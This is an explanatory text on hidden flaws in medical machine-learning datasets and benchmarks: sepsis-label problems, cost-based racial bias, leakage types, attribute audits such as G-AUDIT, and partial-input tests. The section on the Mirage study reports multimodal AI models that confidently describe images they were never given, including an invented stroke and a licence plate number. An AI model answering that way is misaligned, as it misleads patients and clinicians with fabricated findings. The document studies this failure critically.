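Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The model's correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. This is a large improvement and resolves the main objection to the first version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

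The label still limits what these results can show. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which in hospital records requires both a culture and antibiotics. If doctors never suspected sepsis in a patient who had it, that patient counts as healthy, and an alert for the patient counts as a false alarm. The study can therefore show that the model warns doctors earlier about patients they would treat anyway, but not that it finds patients they would have missed. Doctors also saw the alerts during care, so an alert might have prompted the orders for a culture and antibiotics that later made the patient count as a sepsis case. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

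The study also shows why inputs need to be available on time. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless the patient already has a blood count, because these early scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of the sepsis cases at the four sites, and the AUC measures the model's performance only on the patients who remained.

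Hiding the scores from doctors removes the risk that alerts influence the labels. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this for 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they stopped counting at the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. The paper's discussion nevertheless reports no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. The AUC may have been lower in the lactate analysis because it compared sicker patients, among whom sepsis is harder to pick out. The proportion of correct alerts rose at the same time, which fits that explanation.

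A similar effect inflates the overall AUC. About two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department treated and sent home. Almost none of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the patients who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. That figure is more relevant than the overall 0.89 to a hospital that wants to use the alerts on its wards.

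How the moment of prediction is defined matters in the same way. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the revised model in two ways on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. They first used one score per stay, which was the highest from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else, and got an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked at each hour of the stay whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62.

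The second method is closer to what a nurse must decide when an alert appears. It produced 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six for the first. But Tufts used the version without local retraining, and the hour-by-hour figure depends on the time windows the researchers chose. Dutta and colleagues' locally trained model had an AUC of 0.84 for predictions of sepsis within eight hours. We therefore can't use the low figure at Tufts to predict how every hospital's version will perform.

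### When the label measures something else

Whether a sepsis label records what the decision-maker needs to know depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, and the model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

Even a consistent label can mark the wrong time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives two hours' warning of Sepsis-3 would therefore alert them five hours after they would have started treatment, on average. The survey covered only eight cases, and because all of them were sepsis, it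 didn't measure how often the same clinicians would have given antibiotics to patients who didn't need them.

The best-known mismatch between label and target comes from software that many American health systems use to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The target was how much care a patient needed, and the label was how much the patient's care would cost. Sick people cost more, but cost also depends on whether they get care when they are sick. In the hospital's records, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

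The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared the number of chronic illnesses, a more direct measure of need, in Black and White patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated giving places held by healthier White patients to sicker Black patients below the cut-off, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the proportion of enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

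No test against the label would have found this problem. The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and race was not among its inputs. Someone had to notice that the label was cost and compare it with a second measure. That measure counts an illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients saw doctors less often, they may have had more undiagnosed illness, in which case the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

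Once the researchers had identified the problem, changing the label fixed most of it. When models were trained on the same inputs to predict chronic illnesses rather than cost, Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group, up from 14.1%, so the inputs already contained much of the relevant information.

Few developers can measure the target properly for every case, but Obermeyer's approach needs a second measure for only some cases. Developers group those cases by score or label, then check whether the second measure differs between kinds of patient within each group. If it does, the label means different things for different kinds of patient, and developers should find out why before training on it.

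### When treatment has already changed the outcome

An accurate label can still mislead if it depends on what doctors did after the decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

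Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients really did die less often than other patients. The records correctly showed who had asthma and who died. But those deaths and recoveries happened under the usual care, and the hospital wanted to know what would happen to a patient it sent home.

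As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but only 5% die after intensive care. Of the patients without asthma, 10% would die at home and 8% die with ordinary hospital care. A model trained on the hospital's records learns a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 8% for those without, so it ranks the asthma patients first to be sent home, although they would be twice as likely to die there. The model estimates P(death | inputs, usual care), but the decision requires P(death | inputs, sent home). More records of the same kind would make the model's estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the probability the decision requires.

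A neural network trained on the same data had the best AUC, 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team chose logistic regression, a much simpler method, for use with patients. They could have corrected the asthma rule, but they worried that the network had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later found similar patterns when they fitted a readable model to pneumonia data. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of heart disease as signs of lower risk, probably because those patients had received faster or more intensive care too.

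Finding such cases by inspection requires listing the treatments that patients can receive between the decision and the outcome, and asking which patients are more likely to get them. Deleting the asthma field is not enough, because a model may infer asthma from other fields, such as the patient's medicines. If almost every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records contain hardly any evidence about what would happen to such a patient at home, and no analysis of the records can supply that evidence.

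Sepsis models have a milder form of the same problem. A patient who gets antibiotics early may never meet the formal criteria for sepsis, and is then labeled as not having it even though the doctor was right to treat. A model trained on many such patients would underestimate the risk for later patients with the same symptoms.

### Leakage in preparing and testing the data

Researchers can add to the problems in the hospital's own records when they clean, split and sample the data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort these errors into eight types. Their definition of leakage includes any misleading link between inputs and target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data, not only information that would be unavailable at the time of the decision.

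| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team reports a model's accuracy on the patients it learned from |
| Preparing training and test data together | Researchers fill in missing blood pressures with an average that includes the test patients |
| Choosing inputs by using all the data | Some studies of attention-deficit disorder selected brain-scan features from every scan before setting any aside for testing |
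| Duplicates | A merged collection contains the same X-ray twice, once for training and once for testing |
| Inputs the model should not have | X-rays of a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors inserted to treat it |
| Training on the future | A model learns from admissions in 2022 and researchers test it on admissions in 2020 |
| Related cases in training and testing | Scans of one patient are in both sets, so the model can match the person instead of detecting the disease |
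| An unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out borderline patients, who are the hardest to diagnose |

A reviewer checking the fields will find the chest drain if they look at the images and know what a drain is for. Most of the other problems don't show up in the fields, so the reviewer has to read the code that prepares the data. Two quick checks are to search for patient numbers and identical images that appear in both the training and test sets. Both searches should find none, although cropped or recompressed copies need a looser comparison.

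Kapoor and Narayanan collected other researchers' reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, including medicine, political science and computer security. Together the reviews identified 294 affected papers. By 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts show that leakage is widespread, but we can't turn them into a rate because nobody has checked most papers.

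The same paper also reports reruns of studies that predict civil wars, several of which had claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression. Four of the studies that made this claim had data and code that could be checked, and all four contained leakage. Correcting the errors almost eliminated the advantage. In one case, the original researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and most of the values in their test data were missing.

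### Asking experts to decide from the same inputs

Asking experts to decide a sample of cases, the last item on the list, is the check most likely to show that information was lost before it reached the model. The experts must see exactly what the model receives, which for the Mount Sinai hip X-rays means the shrunken images without the patient's notes. Showing them the same images later at full size, in a different order, would reveal whether the archive lacks the information or the shrinking removed it.

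The sample can be small, but it should be large enough to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose an expert judges 60 cases, half of them ill. Someone who guesses will get 30 right on average, and between 23 and 37 right in about 95% of attempts. A score of 35 is weak evidence that the images show who is ill, whereas 50 is strong evidence. The correct answers should come from a more reliable source, such as an operation or a later scan, and not from another look at the same image. Otherwise, the test measures only whether experts agree with each other.

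It also helps to ask the experts what they based each answer on and what else they would want to know. An expert who gets 55 of 60 cases right by spotting chest drains has found leakage, but hasn't shown that the X-rays show the lungs well enough to judge the case. If most experts ask for the same missing item, such as an earlier X-ray for comparison, the developers know what to add.

If experts can make the decision from the model's inputs alone and give relevant reasons, that is good evidence that the inputs contain the needed information, though a model may still ignore it. Failure is harder to interpret, because experts usually train on complete cases and may do badly with an unfamiliar format, such as a table of 60 numbers, that a model can handle well. A model may also detect real signs of disease that no human has learned to see. When experts fail and a model succeeds, the developers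 have to find out whether one of these explanations is right or the model is using a spurious cue.

### What inspection misses

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists cannot do this, and the researchers could not identify the feature that made it possible. Someone inspecting the images one at a time would have seen nothing wrong. With labels like Obermeyer's, a model that reads images could therefore learn to rate Black patients as less needy even if no field in the data records race.

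Inspection also requires someone who knows the history of each field, and often nobody does. A blank in a smoking column may mean that the patient doesn't smoke, that the nurse didn't ask, or that the form didn't include the question before a certain year. The people who designed the form and could explain the blank may have left. With commercial software, a hospital may also depend on the vendor to explain how it built the inputs and the label, as Michigan's researchers found with Epic's billing codes.

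When nobody can explain a field, the developers can ask staff to record new values for a few weeks, noting when and why they made each entry, and then compare these with the old values. If that is impractical, leaving the field out is safer, even if the model's score drops, because a large drop would be a reason to suspect the field more.

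## Which incidental features in a dataset could give the answer away?

Asking how each value got into the data reveals a feature that gives the answer away only if someone thinks to ask about that feature. A collection of skin photographs might record the year, the image size and the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and few dermatologists would think to check whether a photograph's height in pixels is related to cancer. Software can check every recorded attribute, including the ones nobody suspects, before anyone trains a model for the task itself.

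Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe a method of this kind called G-AUDIT, which they developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It has five steps:

1. List the recorded attributes, both of the patients (age, sex) and of the data collection (clinic, camera, year).
2. Measure each attribute's *utility*, which is how much it says about the label.
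3. Measure its *detectability*, which is how well a model can recover it from the input.
4. Rank the attributes on both measures.
5. Plant an artificial attribute in the data to estimate how much damage a cue of the same utility could do.

### Measuring utility and detectability

Both measures use entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A label that is equally likely to be "ill" or "healthy" has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that is already known has an entropy of 0. With Y for the label and A for the attribute, the utility is the mutual information between them:

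utility = MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier example of two hospitals, half of the 2,000 X-rays showed the disease, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The proportion was 90% at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, so H(Y|A) is 0.47 bits when the attribute is the hospital. The hospital's utility is therefore 0.53.

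An attribute with many values, such as the exact width of an image, will match the label slightly by chance. Drenkow and colleagues correct for this and rescale the score so that 0 means a match no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

To measure detectability, they train a network to predict the attribute from the input (X). They split the data into several parts and hold out each part in turn while training on the rest, so the prediction (Â) for each case comes from a network that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the true and predicted values, MI(A;Â), with the same correction.

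This can go wrong if the attribute and the label are related. Suppose the two hospitals had identical scanners and nothing in an image directly revealed where it came from. A network that detected the disease perfectly could still predict the hospital correctly 90% of the time, by predicting "A" for every ill patient. It would seem to be detecting the hospital even though it was detecting only the disease.

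Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, the forerunner of G-AUDIT, demonstrated the problem with an attribute that did not exist. They gave skin images random tags that were more common on malignant lesions and left the images themselves unchanged. When the link with malignancy was strong enough, networks predicted the tags well above chance. The researchers then calculated the information with the label held constant:

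CMI(A;Â|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

On this measure, the tags were undetectable, as they should be. The correction also did not hide real traces. When the researchers added faint noise to some images, the corrected score stayed close to 1 until the noise was so weak that the networks began failing to detect it.

G-AUDIT instead trains a separate network for each value of the label and pools the predictions. This doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example with identical scanners, the network for ill patients would always predict "A" and the network for healthy patients would always predict "B", so the pooled predictions would still be right 90% of the time. Anyone repeating the audit should also calculate the information within each label group. When the utility is low, the pooled and within-group results differ little, because the label can't provide more information about the attribute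 than the two share.

Holding the label constant makes sense only when the label affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray. In intensive care, the measurements come before the label (whether the patient died). Suppose serious wounds and serious infections are unrelated among all patients, but both can kill. Among the patients who died, those without a serious wound are more likely to have had a serious infection, so a network that detects only signs of infection could seem to detect wounds. For data like these, Drenkow and colleagues therefore measure detectability without holding the label constant.

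An attribute is a concern only if it scores high on both measures. If the hospital predicts the disease but leaves no trace in the image, a model that receives only the image can't use it. If an attribute is easy to detect but unrelated to the label, using it would not improve the model's score.

### Year and image size in skin photographs

Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions taken through a magnifying instrument. Each lesion was labeled as malignant or not.

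| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and original size of the photograph are more informative about malignancy than the patient's age, and a network can recover them far more easily. It is surprising that a network can recover the size, because the researchers had cropped and resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit.

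The researchers suggest that year and image size indicate which camera or clinic a photograph came from, though they did not test this. If one clinic mostly photographs suspicious lesions and has its own camera, its photographs will share a size, a few years and a higher rate of cancer. The earlier audit by Pavlak and colleagues supports this explanation. They examined HAM10000, a collection from two sites that later became part of ISIC 2019, and their top concern was the source of the image, ahead of skin colour, rulers and ink marks.

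Traces of a camera can also survive resizing. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied such traces in everyday photographs. They gave each category of object its own JPEG compression setting and varied how many of its images had that setting. The stronger the link between category and compression, the more the trained networks relied on compression to recognise objects. When the link was strong, they did worse on ordinary photographs. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of the camera, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

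Camera settings can also correlate with the subject in ordinary photographs. In a set of about 40 million captioned web images with camera data, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Training networks on images that had been randomly changed in colour, blurred or converted to grey made them much less sensitive to the traces a camera leaves in an image. But dermatologists use colour to judge lesions, so the same changes might remove real evidence from skin photographs.

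Whatever the explanation, a model should not use the year, because photographs taken after the model goes into use will come from years that are not in the training data.

Skin colour has no utility here, so using it would not help a model predict malignancy. The model could still work less well on some skin colours. If the collection has few photographs of dark skin, a model may have learned little about how cancer looks on it, and G-AUDIT does not measure this.

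### How much a weak cue could cost

A feature with a utility of 0.05 can still help predict the answer, even though 0.05 is far below the 0.53 in the hospital example. If 63% of the X-rays from hospital A and 37% of those from hospital B showed the disease, the utility of the hospital would be about 0.05, and ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.63.

Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage with an artificial cue that any network can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. They started with a watermark that matched the label perfectly, then added or removed it on randomly chosen images until its utility fell to the level they wanted to study. If half of the lesions were malignant, a utility of 0.05 would mean a watermark on 63% of the malignant images and 37% of the benign ones.

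They then train a model and test it twice. In the first test, the watermark has the same relation to the label as in training. In the second, every benign image has the watermark and no malignant image does. When the watermark's utility matches that of year or image size, the AUC is about 0.2 lower in the second test. A model with an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary test data could therefore fall to about 0.70 if it relied on such a cue and the relation reversed completely.

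This is close to the worst that could happen with one cue of that strength. The real cues are slightly harder to see than a watermark, and a new clinic is more likely to weaken the relation between cue and answer than to reverse it. But the estimate covers only one cue, and a model that relied on several unrelated ones could lose more.

Pavlak and colleagues tested whether the two measures, utility and detectability, predict damage, using 36 combinations of artificial marks and strengths. Their method correctly identified 32 as visible. The other four were very light compression, which had almost no effect on the models. AUC fell more for marks with higher utility, and among marks with the same utility, the more detectable ones did more damage. All the marks were artificial, so these results are weaker evidence about cues that overlap with real differences between patients.

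### When a blank gives the answer away

The skin audit excluded every photograph with a missing attribute, so it could not show whether missing attributes were related to cancer. In hospital records, a missing value is often informative because there is usually a reason it is missing. For example, a nurse may not have measured a patient's temperature because the patient seemed well, or because the patient was dying.

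Drenkow and colleagues also audited 34,386 records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. The task was to predict death from 40 features of the first 24 hours, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. Missing temperatures were recorded as a negative number, which no living patient could have, so any model could learn to treat that number as a separate category. Many of the most detectable attributes in the audit were missing values of this kind. Others were treatments, such as ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure, which reveal a doctor's judgement as lactate orders do.

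Some attributes had enough utility to lower an average model's AUC by as much as 0.2 if their relation to the label reversed. In a table, a model can often detect an attribute trivially because it is one of the columns. It is harder to decide whether the attribute's relation to the label will last. For example, blank temperature entries would disappear once a unit had monitors that record everyone's temperature.

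Replacing each blank with the average temperature doesn't fully hide which values were missing. If the average is 37.0416 degrees, every patient with exactly that value had a blank. Developers can check for this by training a small model on the completed table to predict which values were originally missing. If it succeeds, the model for the actual task could also detect them.

Lenders' records raise similar problems. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public datasets on loan defaults, accepts a dataset only if missing values don't predict default beyond what its documentation can justify. It also checks that no numeric column has an AUC above 0.95 or below 0.05 (reversing the ranking turns a very low AUC into a very high one) and that a loan's position in the file barely predicts whether the borrower repaid. The audit accepted 19 datasets and rejected seven. Two of the seven had a feature that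 gave away the label, one had labels generated by a rule, and the other four failed because of licences or scrambled data.

G-AUDIT's third test used 5,201 short passages from doctors' notes at Johns Hopkins. The task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients, such as "claims" when it casts doubt on what a patient said. For two of the three kinds of language, medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex.

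A model's decisions could still differ by race and sex even if it detected neither. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that judged notes by specialty could treat these groups differently.

### A quicker test that stops the project

G-AUDIT ranks attributes but has no threshold for failing a dataset, because its scores are hard to compare between datasets. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, propose a simpler test with a fixed limit. They train a small standard classifier on information that should not help predict the disease, such as the image dimensions, and halt the project if its AUC exceeds 0.60. Training takes seconds for about 2,000 images. The researchers work for a company that develops mammography software and has applied for a patent in this area, but they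 have published their code and results.

KAU-BCMD, a collection from Saudi Arabia, was one of six mammography datasets tested. In the researchers' own copy, image dimensions alone separated mammograms that radiologists had rated suspicious from those rated negative with an AUC of 1.00. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any negative one. In a public copy, the AUC was 0.98. Resizing every image removed this difference, but four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.85.

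In the Chinese Mammography Database, about 51% of the cases in the first part are malignant, compared with 98% in the second, so which of the two parts a case belongs to is enough to predict malignancy with an AUC of 0.78. Toufah and colleagues restricted their work to the first part, which passed the tests of dimensions and texture. They later found that the serial number in the patient's identifier predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.99, because the file lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. Three consecutive tenths of the list contained no malignant cases.

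The serial number has very high utility, but a model that receives only the image is not given the number. It is dangerous only if something in the image changes along the list, for example because the hospital replaced its equipment partway through. Toufah and colleagues did not test for this. G-AUDIT's detectability measure would, by training a network to predict the serial number from the image with the diagnosis held constant. It makes sense to run the quick test on everything recorded first, then measure detectability for whatever fails.

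### What a clean result leaves open

The serial number was already in the file, but the dataset passed until someone thought to test that attribute. Attributes that nobody recorded are even harder to catch. Some ISIC photographs, mostly of benign lesions, contain coloured patches that photographers placed beside the lesion. The table above doesn't include these patches because the audit didn't cover them.

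Some newer tools try to find such attributes in the images. *BiasEdit* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to list the contents of each image, then calculates how informative each item is about the class. *S²COPE* (2026) generated descriptions such as "green circular patch" from 29,967 ISIC images without anyone specifying patches in advance. Filters based on these descriptions found 83% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images they selected had one. Choosing which descriptions to filter on still required patch labels. Both tools also rely on cues that words can describe, so they are unlikely to find the camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

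Testing attributes one at a time can also miss cues that work only in combination. Suppose two clinics each photograph 500 ill and 500 healthy patients. Clinic A uses a new camera model for the ill patients and an old one for the healthy patients, and clinic B does the opposite. Half of each clinic's patients are ill, and so are half of the patients photographed with each model, so clinic and camera model each have a utility of zero on their own, even though together they determine the label in every case.

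Developers can catch this by treating clinic and camera as a single attribute. Seven attributes make a manageable 21 pairs, but forty make 780, and many combinations will then have too few patients for a reliable estimate.

Toufah and colleagues may have found a milder case in CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned mammogram films. Malignant and benign images shared many of the same sizes, but a classifier that used all the dimensions together had an average AUC of 0.65. The evidence is weak because the researchers decided to average over repeated splits after seeing the results, and two of the three groups of images passed when tested on the official split. Image size in these films may also partly reflect breast size, so it could carry some real information about the patient.

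Low detectability doesn't prove that a feature is safe either, because a different network might find what the first one missed. *SHORTKIT-ML* tests the internal numbers of trained models. Its simple classifiers could recover patients' sex from chest X-ray models but not their race, while several of its other tests flagged both. But three of its 13 tests raise an alarm even on random data with nothing to find, so agreement among the tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Drenkow and colleagues recommend measuring detectability with several kinds of model.

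High scores also need judgement, because a medically valid attribute can score high. Age predicts breast cancer with an AUC of 0.67 in the first part of the Chinese database, since cancer is more common in older women. Toufah and colleagues report that figure but never stop a project because of it. The figure is a useful minimum, because a model that does no better than 0.67 has not shown that it gets anything from the image beyond the patient's age. Pavlak and colleagues likewise left age, sex and lesion location out of their ranking of concerns.

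Neither utility nor detectability shows what a trained model will do. A model may ignore year and image size if the lesion gives a clearer answer, and a dataset with unremarkable scores can still produce a model that ignores the evidence. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) built an example from a question-answering test. Background information about the questions predicted the outputs only moderately well, yet swapping the evidence between questions had no measurable effect on the outputs.

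## What can the model still answer when the relevant input is removed?

Developers can test whether a model relies on a shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is. They remove the evidence that should decide the answer and measure how well the model still does. In the Alzheimer's recordings, a near-perfect score on the silent stretches showed that there was a cue before anyone had identified it.

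This is a *partial-input test*, and it has four steps:

1. Choose what to withhold.
2. Work out what guessing would score.
3. Score an existing model on what remains.
4. Train a fresh model on what remains, and score it on cases it has not seen.

Suppose a test asks questions about X-rays, each with five options. The evidence should be in the image, so the developers withhold the image and keep the question and options. Random guessing would get 20% right. But if the correct answer were B in 30% of the questions, a model could score 30% by always choosing B, so the baseline would be 30%.

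Suppose the answers are evenly spread, and an existing model gets 70% right with the images and 45% without them. It keeps 45/70, or 64%, of its accuracy. But a model that guessed at random would keep 20/70, or 29%, so it is fairer to subtract chance from both scores:

share kept above chance = (score without − chance) / (score with − chance)

Here the share is (45 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 50%.

The fourth step can find cues in the text that the third misses, because the third only tests what one existing model can do without the image. That model might score 20% on the text alone because it has never seen questions by these writers, while a model trained on a few hundred of them might score 60%.

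The method became well known in 2018 through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two teams, led by Gururangan and Poliak, trained classifiers that received only the second sentence. Such classifiers did much better than always choosing the most common label, even though nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without reading both, according to Brown, Yang and colleagues in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). By 2015, researchers working on questions about images had reported similar tests with only the question as input.

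### Why a low score does not clear the data

Suppose that in a collection of X-rays, only the images of broken bones have a white border, because they all come from one clinic. Half of the questions ask "Is the bone broken?" and half ask "Is the bone intact?". The answer to each question is "yes" half the time, so a text-only model scores 50%, which is chance. But a model that also gets the image can answer every question from the border and the wording, without using the part of the image that shows the bone.

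The test misses this cue because the developers withheld the border along with the bone. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber warned in 2019 that a failed partial-input test can mislead in this way, and Brown and colleagues accept that no such test detects a cue that involves the part withheld. Blacking out only the bone would expose the cue here, because the border would still be visible. Repeating the test with smaller pieces missing therefore helps.

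### Answers about images that do not exist

Partial-input tests are easy to run on current language models that accept images, because these models often answer even when there is no image. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without any images to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used GPT-5 to count "mirages", which they defined as replies that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

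The models gave such replies more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate. When asked to look for signs of a stroke in a brain scan, it described a large stroke in the left half of the brain.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common replies, but the model named an illness more often, and many of the illnesses were urgent, such as heart attacks and melanoma. These prompts falsely stated that one image was attached, so the results apply best to failed uploads. Models more often pointed out that an image was missing in the companies' own chat applications,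 until the researchers added a similar statement.

It would be safer for a model to ask for a missing image, but because models tend to answer anyway, researchers can give them an ordinary exam with the images left out. Asadi and colleagues did this with four models and six public tests, and report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across tests and was highest on medical ones.

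These percentages do not subtract chance. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scored 75% with the images would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by tossing a coin. The paper also gives the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images, which allows the correction for two tests with five options per question:

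| Test and model | With images | Without | Accuracy kept | Kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

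Without the images, two of the models keep more than half of their advantage over guessing, which is a lot for tests of image reading. Gemini-3-Pro, which scored highest with the images, depended on them much more. Its figures don't fit the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. On MicroVQA, which tests the reading of microscope images, it scored 32.1% without the images and gained 36.7 points with them.

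### Telling the model that the image is missing

To find questions that don't need an image, researchers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 university subjects, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and unchanged in two.

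They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image can use hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. That may be right, but the comparison covers only one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, which could itself have affected the results. Either way, a developer who only asks models to guess may underestimate how well they can answer from the text alone. It is safer to try both wordings and use the higher score.

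Another result suggests that some models have learned about the tests themselves. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images went up when the prompt mentioned a test by name. These tests are public, so their questions or similar ones may have been in its training data.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues took the fourth step with ReXVQA, a test of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They removed the images from 100,000 of the test's public training questions and used those questions to train a language model that cannot process images. The model has only 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), far fewer than the largest models have. They report that it beat all the leading models on questions the test's makers keep private, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable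 from the official ones.

Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the company behind the language model released it about nine months before ReXVQA came out. The comparison with radiologists is easy to misread, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions in the same style and the radiologists had no such practice. The model can't process images, so it would be useless to a patient with an X-ray. The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA, from any model, is no evidence that the model can read X-rays.

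### Patterns in the test or knowledge of the world

A model can do well without images because the test has regular patterns or because the model knows a lot. Brown and colleagues separate the two by training on the test set itself, which is normally forbidden. They do this because many tests have no training questions, and a pattern may exist only in the questions that the designers selected. They divide a test into five parts and test a text-only model on each part after training it on the questions and answers in the other four. The model's gain over its score before training measures how much the test's own patterns reveal about the answers.

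| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench has questions about the layout of rooms in videos, and CV-Bench has questions about such things as which of two objects is closer. The questions in both come from templates, and the patterns in them are easy to find. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's distance questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and bookcases are the closer object in none of 42.

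Training raised the model's score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions but by only 5.4 on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that need the image. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on the VSI-Bench questions and about the same on MMStar, so a developer who stopped at the third step would have thought the two tests equally sound.

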